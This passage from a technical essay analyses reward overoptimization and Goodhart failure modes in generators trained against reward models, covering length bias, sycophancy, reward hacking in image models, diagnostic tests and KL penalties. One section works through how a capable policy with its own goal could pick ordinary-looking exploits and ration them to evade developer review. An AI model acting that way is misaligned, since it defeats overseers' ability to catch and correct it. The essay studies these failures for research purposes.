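Han and colleagues expect manifold drift to be more dangerous in robotics, where it would mean unexpected behaviour. Reinforcement learning for robots has long used pathwise gradients. In an actor-critic method, an actor network outputs an action a in each state s, and a critic network evaluates that action by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward. In the deterministic version, the developer differentiates the critic's estimate with respect to the action and uses this gradient to adjust the actor.

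A critic differs from a reward model in that its training labels depend partly on its own estimates. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the label is

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the actor's next action and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. If the actor's preference for overrated actions inflates each label by b, the inflation feeds into the next labels and settles at b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 per step becomes 10.

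*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that such overestimation occurs in practice. On simulated walking tasks, the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the rewards the actor went on to earn. The cause is largely regressional. The critic's estimates are noisy, and the actor moves towards actions with favourable errors, as the analyst in the optimizer's curse does.

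Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the label. If both have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 too low. They prefer this bias because the actor does not learn to favor actions that the critics underrate. TD3 also adds a little random noise to the next action when computing the label, so that narrow peaks in the critic's estimate have less effect.

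Taking the lower estimate is less effective against leftover slopes. In the two-dimensional example, two evaluators with slopes of 0.5 and −0.2 in x₂ would penalize movement off the line on both sides, because one score falls whichever way x₂ moves. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 would still reward increasing x₂. With two or more unconstrained directions, both scores nearly always rise in some direction.

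This second problem dominates when the agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls it extrapolation error. The label requires an estimate for the actor's next action, which may be unlike any action recorded in a similar state. If the estimate is too high, the actor moves towards that action, and no new experience corrects the mistake. In one experiment, one agent collected data while both it and a second agent learned from that data. The second agent performed much worse.

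Their remedy, BCQ, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, samples several candidates from it, adjusts each within narrow limits, and picks the one with the highest critic score. This is close to best-of-n, since the actor can follow the critic's gradient only within those limits.

The two papers match the split between regressional error and off-manifold exploitation fairly well, but part of the contrast comes from whether the evaluator keeps receiving new data. An agent that is still exploring tries the overrated action, earns less than expected, and lowers its estimate. If the action was unfamiliar, it also becomes part of the training data. A reward model that stays fixed while the generator trains is closer to an agent that receives no new data, because no new labels correct its errors.

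## Where do causal and adversarial Goodhart fall?

Only two of the four Goodhart variants pair with either on-manifold or off-manifold exploitation. The other two, causal and adversarial Goodhart, can occur both among outputs that resemble the evaluator's training data and among outputs that don't. Causal Goodhart depends on how someone obtained a high score, and adversarial Goodhart depends on whether another agent has an interest in the result. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions of these two variants don't mention extreme scores or a region of observation.

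### Selecting long answers and lengthening answers

Long answers are often better than short ones because a writer with more to say needs more words. In that case informativeness causes both length and quality, and length has no effect of its own. Gao and colleagues use this example to explain causal Goodhart, and a small model makes it precise. Let I be how informative an answer is and P how much padding it contains, meaning words that add nothing. Then

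length = I + P

quality = I.

Suppose I and P are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.25. If an evaluator responds only to length, its best prediction of quality is 0.8 × length.

Best-of-n yields the quality that this evaluator predicts. With n = 1,000, the winning answer's score and quality both average 2.90, because the generator's long answers are mostly long because they are informative. But if the developer has the generator add two points of padding to every answer, the score rises by 1.6 and the quality does not change. Length did correlate with quality, but the correlation came from informativeness, and padding adds length without adding information.

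Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where such an intervention can occur. In the simplest case, someone changes the metric directly, as with padding or the image generator that wrote a number into its pictures instead of drawing that many animals. Someone can also change a link in the chain from the goal to the metric, or a cause that the two share. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises pupils' marks on two correlated tests. The remaining differences between pupils then come from other factors, so a mark on one test probably predicts the other less well than before.

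The next table shows how padding changes an average answer. The last two columns show how often the base generator produces answers at least as long, or with at least as much padding.

| Padding added | Predicted quality | Actual quality | Answers at least this long | Answers with at least this much padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 44 |
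| 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 1 in 260,000 | practically none |

Causal Goodhart can occur on or off the manifold, even though the mechanism is the same in every row. With half a point of padding, the answer resembles many in the training data, so the exploitation is on-manifold. With two points, the answer's length and informativeness are each ordinary, but the combination is rare. Only about one base answer in 700,000 is at least that long and no more informative than average, so even the 180,000 responses in Gao and colleagues' larger training sets would probably include none. With five points, the length alone almost never occurs.

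Real evaluators process the whole text, so they can learn to distinguish padding from content, but they need labelled examples in which the two vary separately. Such examples are common at half a point of padding and absent at two points, so a real evaluator is more likely to fail at two points, where the combination of padding and content is unfamiliar.

### Does causal Goodhart behave like regressional Goodhart?

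Gao and colleagues call causal Goodhart a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to behave similarly in their experiments. This is right for best-of-n, since length equals quality plus padding, which makes the model above the regressional model with padding as the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant argue more generally that a mistake about causes leads to causal Goodhart if someone intervenes, but to regressional or extremal Goodhart if someone only selects.

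In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also a form of selection. The best generator under such a penalty reweights the base generator's outputs by score alone, so the average quality at each score doesn't change.

Actual training may not reach that optimum, and Gao and colleagues ran most of their training without a KL penalty. Suppose the generator's parameters set average informativeness and average padding but leave the scatter around both fixed. Informativeness and padding raise the score at the same rate, so a policy gradient increases them equally. To match the length that best-of-1,000 reaches, it adds 1.81 points of each. Quality then rises by 1.81, compared with 2.90 under best-of-1,000. The gold reward still rises in a straight line with the proxy, so a plot of the two would look regressional, with a larger gap.

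The resemblance ends once the generator's answers contain everything it knows about the question. After that, only padding can raise the score, and quality stops improving. If padding also annoys readers, so that each point of it lowers quality by 0.3 points, the best prediction of quality becomes 0.74 × length, and selecting long answers still tends to improve quality. Adding a point of padding, however, raises the score by 0.74 while lowering quality. Independent, normally distributed noise can never make the gold reward fall as the score rises, but adding padding can. Causal Goodhart may therefore have contributed to the decline that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

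Their paper also uses answer length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. In that version, longer answers are always better in the training data, and the evaluator extrapolates to lengths where this no longer holds. Both versions end with answers that are too long, but at moderate lengths, lengthening an answer improves it in the extremal version and not in the causal one.

### Do reward models reward length itself?

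Padding raises a generator's score only if the evaluator rewards length itself. Comparing the scores of long and short answers in a dataset cannot show whether it does, because long answers also differ in other ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each answer to change a single attribute, but the model also made unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. To cancel out these changes, they had the model rewrite the new version to restore the original attribute, then compared the two rewrites.

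To test the method, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A plain comparison of scores and a comparison based on one rewrite both wrongly suggested that the reward model penalised an initial vowel. The double rewrite gave an effect near zero. When they applied it to leading reward models of the time, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in the plain comparison. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of measurement.

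Language models that act as judges also seem to reward the information in an answer more than its length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare answers with the same answers pasted three times. The tripled answers won less than half the time. Answers to a prompt that requested more detail beat the originals, which beat concise ones, so Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. But more information is not always better, as when GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive and human raters preferred a shorter answer.

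*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method to measure the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges for five features of answers. The models preferred the wordier version of an answer in 60.1% of pairs and the version with lists or similar structure in 89.5%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, because people liked lists too, so a strong preference is not necessarily an error. They disagreed with people on more than 50% of the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness.

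The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models had apparently turned a modest pattern in the data into a rule and applied it where people did not. However, the human comparison used only 100 pairs per feature.

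By 2026, the length bias in some reward models had reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words) or verbose (about 477). An older model favoured the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models favoured it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred an incorrect answer to a correct but verbose one. Fein and colleagues note that the newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

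*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which proposes training a reward model to separate the causes of quality from incidental features, also finds that ordinary reward models give longer mathematical answers lower scores. However, it compares answers of different natural lengths, and longer answers may belong to harder problems. Reber and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison.

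Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, can score higher than a truthful answer even when nobody intervenes. Fein and colleagues chose questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five reward models they tested then favoured the wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set containing misconceptions. For a significant share of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, so best-of-n will tend to pick agreement on those prompts too. This failure is not causal, since selection alone produces it, and it need not be off-manifold, since agreeing with a user is common behaviour.

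Intervening to shorten responses can also do damage. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The next table compares runs with no penalty to runs with the highest penalty. The third row shows how well the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

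| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the shift as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to prefer confident answers anyway. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. A simpler explanation for part of the drop in trivia accuracy is that the model had less room to work out an answer before giving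 it. The published results don't separate the two explanations.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that length and sycophancy are linked. They examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage sycophancy, though their training runs showed no significant change in it.

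### Adversarial examples without an adversary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, such as the images that projected gradient descent produced in the classifier experiments. A generator that follows an evaluator's gradient to a bad output has found something very similar, but the failure is adversarial Goodhart only if an agent with different goals causes it. The gradient has no purpose of its own, although a person who runs the search may have one.

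One of the models in Manheim and Garrabrant shows how such an agent can succeed without producing anything strange. The regulator selects on

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X,

where X is an error. The agent acts first, and selects on

agent's metric = agent's goal × X.

For example, suppose a company supplies the candidate answers from which a developer picks the highest-scoring one. Let X be +1 if an answer sounds confident, which the evaluator overrates, and −1 if it does not. Let the company's goal be +1 if the answer recommends the company's product and −1 if it does not. The four kinds of answer are equally common at first. The company then keeps only the confident answers that recommend its product and the hesitant ones that do not, so X times the goal is always +1.

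Half the remaining answers recommend the product, as before, so the set looks unbiased. But the developer picks the highest-scoring answer, which is a confident one, and every confident answer now recommends the product. The base generator could easily have written any of these answers, so the exploitation is entirely on-manifold, and inspecting single answers would not reveal it.

A trained generator is in a different position from this company, because the developer supplies its incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures under incentives cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the normal cobra effect, the agent intervenes on a cause that the regulator overlooked, as the breeders did. In the "non-causal cobra effect", the agent only selects, and its selection worsens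 regressional Goodhart or produces extremal Goodhart. In both cases, the incentive changes the agent's goal to

new goal = original goal + regulator's metric.

The non-causal version most closely matches a generator trained against an evaluator, with the proxy reward as the metric. If the generator has no goal of its own, the formula reduces to the proxy reward, and calling the result adversarial adds nothing to the regressional or extremal explanation. If the generator does have its own goal, it will use that goal to choose among high-scoring outputs, and may accept a slightly lower score to serve it. The two cases can look identical in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward.

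### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's original classification, argues that the adversarial category is too broad. It also objects that this category is defined by agents while the others are statistical, making it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. Its author later accepted that mixing agent-based and statistical categories is probably unavoidable, but still wanted to divide the adversarial category.

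The categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an adversary may work through regressional, extremal or causal effects. In a reply to the post, Manheim went further, arguing that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure mode caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" refers to the cause of a failure and the other labels refer to its mechanism, so a developer could ask about each separately.

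The same post questions whether regressional Goodhart belongs in the classification. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, height is as good a guide to ability among tall players as among players generally. The shrinkage formula supports this view, because each further point of proxy reward brings the same gain in gold reward. The correlation does weaken among top-scoring outputs, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated, but the post does not count that as a Goodhart effect. If the objection is right, none of the variants naturally corresponds to on-manifold exploitation.

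Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* offers an alternative scheme that classifies all the variants by what the optimizer was wrong about. The optimizer may assume the wrong causal structure, as when a developer believes that length produces quality. It may have the right structure but the wrong function, as when it models a curved relationship as a straight line. Or it may be wrong about the distribution of the random part, for example by assuming light tails when they are heavy. In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of an error of function.

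Mateusz's scheme is clearer than the original about causal failures, but not about adversarial ones. It treats adversarial Goodhart as a case in which the environment has changed between learning and acting. This leaves out an important feature of opponents, which is that they respond to the developer's next correction. A website that starts cutting off long answers also changes the environment, but it doesn't respond in this way. The scheme also puts adversaries under errors about randomness, where what looks like noise is in fact someone's choice.

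### Why exploitation by a capable policy could look typical

Evaluator gradients tend to point off the manifold because most directions lead there. A capable policy, meaning a generator that can reason about its situation, might behave differently if it has a goal of its own and knows that the developer examines unusual outputs. Suppose it can choose between a bizarre answer that gains 5 points with a 70% chance of discovery and an ordinary-looking answer that gains 2 points with a 5% chance of discovery. If discovery cancels the gain, the bizarre answer averages 1.5 points and the ordinary one 1.9, but an optimizer that responds only to the score would still choose the bizarre answer.

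Such ordinary-looking exploits probably exist. On the concentric spheres, errors lay close to typical points and were no less probable than other points. The policy could also limit how often it used an exploit, so that reviewers would rarely see one. Whether its outputs were on or off the manifold would then depend on the developer's checks as much as on the evaluator's weaknesses.

However, exploits that look typical don't prove that a generator has goals, because an ordinary optimizer will also favour them if the developer subtracts a penalty for unusual outputs from the reward.

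Gao and colleagues (2022) did not expect their results to reflect adversarial Goodhart, because their GPT-3 models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could. Their curves therefore can't be used to predict what happens when a policy chooses its exploits to avoid detection.

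## How can one tell which effect is at work?

When a generator's score rises but its outputs get worse, the developer can run five kinds of test to find the mechanism. Three examples from earlier sections show what each test detects. In the first, the evaluator's error is independent, normally distributed noise, and best-of-1,000 picks the output. In the second, the evaluator is the straight line fitted to outputs with x between 0 and 1, and the optimizer has reached x = 10. In the third, the evaluator has a leftover slope in x₂, a feature that never varied in its training data, and a pathwise step has moved an output from (0, 0) to (2, 1).

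| Test | Normal noise | Straight-line fit | Leftover slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: score and gold reward | 3.62 and 2.90 | 9.02 and 0.00 | 2.50 and −3.00 |
| Gold reward as the score rises | Rises steadily | Peaks at a score of 4.52 | Peaks at a score of 0.50 |
| Average score after retraining from a new seed | 2.90 | 9.02 | 2.00 |
| Score after labelling such outputs and retraining | 2.90 | 0.01 | −3.00 |
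| Score after moving the output back to the labelled data | 3.62 (already there) | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| Effect of changing one feature | No feature to change | x from 9 to 10: score +0.9, gold −0.9 | x₂ from 0 to 1: score +0.5, gold −5 |

### The shape of the curve

The simplest test is to plot the average gold reward against the proxy reward as optimization proceeds. Independent normal noise should produce a rising line with a slope below one, while extremal Goodhart should produce a peak. But heavy-tailed errors, padding that annoys readers, and errors that depend on quality can also produce a peak.

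A rising line can also mislead. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the straight-line evaluator's score rises by 1.8 points and the gold reward by 1.2, a fraction of 0.67. A developer who stopped there would see what looks like ordinary shrinkage, although the example contains no noise and the gold reward will soon fall as x increases.

### Retraining from a new seed

To separate errors that depend on the random seed from errors that evaluators share, a developer can train a second evaluator on the same data from different random initial weights. The developer then rescores the optimized outputs with it, without optimizing against it. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the second does not systematically overrate outputs that the first selected, so in the normal-noise example its average score equals the gold reward, 2.90. If half of the error variance is common to both, its average score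 is 3.26, and half of the first evaluator's overestimate remains.

Least squares gives the same straight line whatever the seed. Padding also still scores well with a new seed if the evaluator learned from its data that long answers are better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics (2026)* describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If it learned this from the preference data, a new seed would probably reproduce the error.

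Rescoring the outputs with a second evaluator helps explain the ambiguous peak. If the peak came from heavy-tailed errors that depend on the seed, the extreme scores collapse, whereas the straight line's score of 9.02 does not change.

In the leftover-slope example, the new seed gives the evaluator a new slope in x₂. If slopes average zero, the average score falls from 2.50 to 2.00. This removes the exploit's gain of 0.50, but the new score still exceeds the gold reward by 5, because the evaluator can't learn a penalty on x₂ that is absent from its data, whatever the seed. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

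The spread of scores across several evaluators is more useful as a warning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models (2025)* measures it as the standard deviation across reward models trained with different seeds or on different parts of the data, and treats a large spread as a sign of an unfamiliar output. If the leftover slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread is zero on the line and 0.5 at x₂ = 1. Training on different data can also reveal errors that all seeds share. For example, a quadratic fitted to 1,000 noisy labels may be several points off at x = 10. Refitting it with a new seed reproduces that error, but refitting it to a fresh sample of labels does not.

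### Scoring with a different evaluator

Image researchers more often rescore outputs with an evaluator that someone else trained on other data for a somewhat different purpose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a measure of overoptimization in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to increase its score from one evaluator, such as the LAION aesthetic predictor, and plotted the score from a second, such as ImageReward, against the first score. They interpret a decline or a slow rise in the second score as overoptimization.

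The plot's horizontal axis is the training score, so readers can compare methods at the same level of optimization. Zhang and colleagues also compared images by eye at an aesthetic score of about 7. Both AlignProp, which uses evaluator gradients, and DDPO, which does not, produced images with noticeably uniform style, background and lighting.

A second evaluator can give a low score even when the first made no error. In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on three evaluators and rescored the images with a fourth, the human-preference model HPSv2. Methods without a KL penalty often ended with much lower HPSv2 scores, especially after training on the aesthetic predictor. But HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so the lower scores may reflect a poorer match to the prompt, which the aesthetic predictor was never meant to measure.

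A high score from a second evaluator does not prove quality, because evaluators can share a weakness. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B separately on four rewards: a human-preference score (HPS), an object detector, a model that checks images against prompts, and a combination of the first two. Training on the detector or the prompt checker raised that evaluator's own score but lowered the scores for human preference and aesthetics. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for correct composition. Yet all four generators produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

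Hong and colleagues then tested eight existing evaluators on 202 pairs of images, each containing one image with such artefacts and one without. The evaluators scored the clean image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. Two of them, the aesthetic predictor (42%) and the quality model MANIQA (39%), did worse than chance, so optimizing against them may encourage artefacts. The object detector reached 58%, but it gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. The artefacts usually do not change its score, so optimizing against it creates little pressure to add or remove them.

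### Labelling the optimized outputs

If the evaluator fails because its training data contained nothing like the optimized outputs, labelling some of those outputs and retraining should help. But in the normal-noise example, if nothing in an output distinguishes quality from error, retraining can only multiply the evaluator's scores by 0.8. The scores become accurate on average, but best-of-n still picks the same outputs.

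If half of the enlarged training set consists of outputs at x = 10, the new straight line gives them a score of 0.01, which is almost exactly right. But the line now slopes downwards, so it wrongly ranks x = 0 above x = 1. It also explains less than 60% of the variation in its own training labels, compared with 99.9% before. This poor fit indicates that the evaluator is too simple; a quadratic trained on the same labels would make no errors.

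With the leftover slope, retraining changes the weight on x₂ from 0.5 to −5, which gives every labelled output its correct score. But the evaluator now scores (2, −1) at 7, while the gold reward there is −3. A developer who checked only the labelled outputs would conclude that retraining had solved the problem. The test is therefore incomplete until someone optimizes against the new evaluator and labels the resulting outputs.

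In a related experiment, Hong and colleagues used about 200 generated images, some with artefacts and some without, to tune a vision-language model's prompt for detecting artefacts. The resulting evaluator preferred the clean image in 80% of pairs. This shows that a few labels can make artefacts detectable, but not that missing labels caused the original failures, because the new evaluator also uses a different network and has a narrower task. Retraining one of the eight original evaluators on the same images would have tested that explanation more directly.

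### Distance from the evaluator's data

A more direct way to tell on-manifold from off-manifold exploitation is to measure how much an output resembles the evaluator's training data. For text, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train a language model to predict each next token in the preference data. They call a response unsupported if it contains even one token to which this model gives a probability of zero. (In practice, this requires a cut-off slightly above zero.)

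Researchers paired responses that a generator produced during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The evaluator agreed with the gold model about which was better in 75.91% of pairs for supported responses, close to its accuracy on ordinary test data, and in 58.10% for unsupported responses. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

The gap suggests that unfamiliar outputs cause many errors, but training time and response length may also contribute to it. Unsupported responses are more common late in training, when the optimizer has had more time to find evaluator errors of every kind. Long responses are also more likely to be unsupported. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses and 63% of 1,000-token responses are unsupported. Familiar outputs also lead to many errors, since at these evaluator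 error rates, when half of the responses are unsupported, the supported half still accounts for over a third of the mistakes.

The fact that an input comes from a different dataset is weaker evidence that it is unfamiliar. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained an ordinary reward model on 400,000 comparisons. Its accuracy was 72.1% on held-out pairs from the same source, and 73.4% and 71.2% on pairs from two datasets they classed as out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation (2025)* gives a reward model a second output that labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar, and reports that this output accurately distinguishes chat from reasoning tasks. Distinguishing an optimized chat answer from an ordinary one is probably harder, because both answers are on the same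 topic.

The network's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing a text, may help with that task. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared groups of eight overoptimized and eight normal responses to the same prompt and found that hidden states were more similar within each kind than between the two. However, the comparison began with responses already sorted into the two kinds, so it does not show that a developer could find the overoptimized ones from the distance between hidden states alone.

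Density estimates are especially unreliable in high dimensions. Suppose ordinary outputs have 10,000 independent, normally distributed features. The log-density of these outputs has a standard deviation of about 71 nats. An exploit that pushes a single feature ten standard deviations from its average lowers the log-density by only about 50 nats, so the output's total log-density still looks ordinary.

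A developer can move the output back to the data and rescore it instead of measuring the distance. In the leftover-slope example, moving (2, 1) to (2, 0) lowers the score by 0.50 and raises the gold reward by 5. But this can also undo real progress. Moving the straight-line example from x = 5 back to x = 1 reduces the gold reward from 2.50 to 0.90. The method also requires an accurate model of the manifold, which Shamir and colleagues lacked for ImageNet.

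### Image-distance scores

For images, researchers often use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A network converts each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of those features. With a single feature, it equals

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in each set.

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, use FID to measure reward hacking. They trained the image generator SDXL on human preferences with different KL penalty weights and treated the model with a weight of 2,000 as healthy. They classed three models with weaker penalties as hacked and measured each one's FID from the healthy model on 1,000 prompts. They then repeated the measurement after applying DeRaDiff, which blends each model with the base generator to imitate the stronger penalty.

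| Weight of KL penalty | FID of hacked model | FID after DeRaDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The distance from the healthy model falls as the penalty gets stronger, as expected. But the repaired version of the worst model is still slightly further from the healthy one than the mildly hacked model was before any repair. A developer therefore cannot tell from an FID of about 50 whether a model is mildly hacked or repaired. Part of that distance may be sampling error, since FID is above zero even for two small batches from the same generator. Comparing two batches from the healthy model would show how much.

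FID also cannot separate on-manifold from off-manifold exploitation. Suppose images are compared on one feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set. A generator that always produces the average image then has an FID of 1, and so does one whose images have all shifted by one standard deviation. The first generator has lost variety but produces nothing unfamiliar. Moreover, neither DeRaDiff nor *VARD* computes FID against the evaluator's training data. DeRaDiff uses the output of a healthy model as the reference set, and *VARD* uses the output of the pretrained generator.

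It is also unclear whether the most distant models exploited an evaluator. The model with a weight of 500 scored lower than the healthy one on PickScore (0.2273 against 0.2313), HPSv2 and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Manujith and colleagues trained directly on preference pairs, so they optimized an implicit score, which may have risen while these three fell. Still, a developer could have noticed the damage from these three scores without measuring distance.

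### Changing one feature

The most direct test for causal Goodhart is to change a single feature, such as length, and measure the effect on both the proxy and gold rewards. In the earlier example, adding two points of padding to an average answer raises the score by 1.6 without changing quality. Changing only that feature is difficult, as Reber and colleagues' double rewrites showed. The result can also depend on the starting point. In the straight-line example, raising x by 1 adds 0.7 to the gold reward at x = 1 but subtracts 0.9 at x = 9, so testing an edit on ordinary outputs would not show how it affects optimized ones.

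A common alternative is to leave the answers unchanged and adjust their ratings for length. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training (2025)*, length-controlled evaluation is now widespread. In the padding example, the best-of-1,000 answer is exactly as good as a typical base answer of the same length, so its adjusted advantage is zero. An average answer with two points of padding gets −1.6. The adjustment correctly separates selection from padding, but it also removes the 2.90 points of real improvement that selection produced.

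Breaking a single score into parts can suggest which feature to change. *AutoRubric-T2I (2026)* shows an image that was optimized for the preference model HPSv3 and gets a high overall score. When scored on separate criteria, the image does well on superficial visual quality but badly on matching the details of the prompt.

### What the tests cannot separate

In a real training run, several effects usually act together. If an output benefits from both the noise and the leftover slope in the examples, a new seed lowers its score by 0.72 + 0.50 = 1.22 on average. From this drop alone, the developer cannot tell that the noise accounts for 0.72 points of the gap between score and gold reward, while the move off the line accounts for 5.50. Moving the output back to the data first would separate the two, if the developer knows where the data lie.

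None of the five tests detects an agent's goals. In the earlier example of a company that supplies only confident answers recommending its product, every answer is ordinary. A new evaluator trained on the same data would probably overrate confidence too. A developer would have to compare the recommendations in the selected and rejected answers, and would need a reason to make that comparison.

Most of the tests also depend on a gold reward that is itself a model's estimate. In their optimization experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the evaluators on 20,000 comparisons from a large dataset and the gold model, which has 7 billion parameters, on the whole dataset. Any bias in those comparisons could affect both models. If half the evaluator's error variance in the normal-noise example also appears in the gold model, the best-of-1,000 output gets a measured gold reward of 3.26 instead of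 2.90, and the measured gap is half the true one.

The choice of gold model can change whether training appears to have helped. On WISE, a separate image benchmark, every generator that Hong and colleagues trained scored higher than the untrained one on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Yet when they inspected the images themselves, they found distorted objects after every kind of training. The generator trained on HPS improved from 0.36 to 0.45 in realism, even though they describe its images as unrealistic and oversaturated.

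## What do limits on the generator's movement fix?

### The KL penalty

A developer who can't correct an evaluator's errors can still make them harder to reach. The standard method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Each nat of divergence from the base generator subtracts β from the objective. The best generator under this rule gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(proxy(y)/β). If the base generator never produces y, this product is zero however high the score, because giving y any probability would make the divergence infinite, and no finite gain in proxy reward could offset that.

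In theory, then, the penalty completely rules out images off the base generator's manifold. Han and colleagues apply this argument to direct training on preference pairs, which also derives from a KL-penalized objective, and call manifold drift "theoretically illegal". In practice, the protection is weaker. FlowDPO replaces the probabilities of images with reconstruction errors, which removes the constraint on the support. Reinforcement learning methods usually compare the two generators' denoising steps instead of their finished images. If the random noise added at each step has a standard deviation of σ and the generators' predictions differ by m, the penalty for that step is m²/(2σ²), which is finite for every m.

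A finite penalty can still be enough, for example with the evaluator that has a leftover slope of 0.5 in x₂. As before, the base generator's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in x₁ and 0.1 in x₂. The best generator shifts each feature by its variance times the score's slope, divided by β. At β = 0.5, x₁ rises by 2 and x₂ by only 0.01, so the gold reward rises by almost 2.

Now suppose the base generator varies as much in x₂ as in x₁, but the labels come from an older generator that did not vary in x₂. The same penalty then lets x₂ rise by 1, and the gold reward falls by 3. Yet this generator has moved only 2.5 nats from its starting point, compared with 2.0 in the first case. The penalty measures distance from the base generator, not from the evaluator's training data.

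Making a rare output inside the support much more common also adds little to the KL divergence. Raising the frequency of a one-in-a-million output to 1% adds 0.08 nats, as in the earlier example, and doing the same for a one-in-10¹² output adds only 0.22. This is why heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty. The penalty therefore works better against extremal failures that require most outputs to change than against those that require only a few very unusual ones.

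### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained a generator against a 1.2-billion-parameter evaluator with several penalty weights. At a given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the weight, although penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward. A penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already limits how far each update moves the generator from its recent version, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they did not know.

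Early stopping helps only if the gold reward eventually falls. With the straight-line evaluator, the best place to stop is x = 5, but the developer needs some measurement of gold reward to find it. With independent normal noise, there is no best place to stop, and stopping early only gives up improvement.

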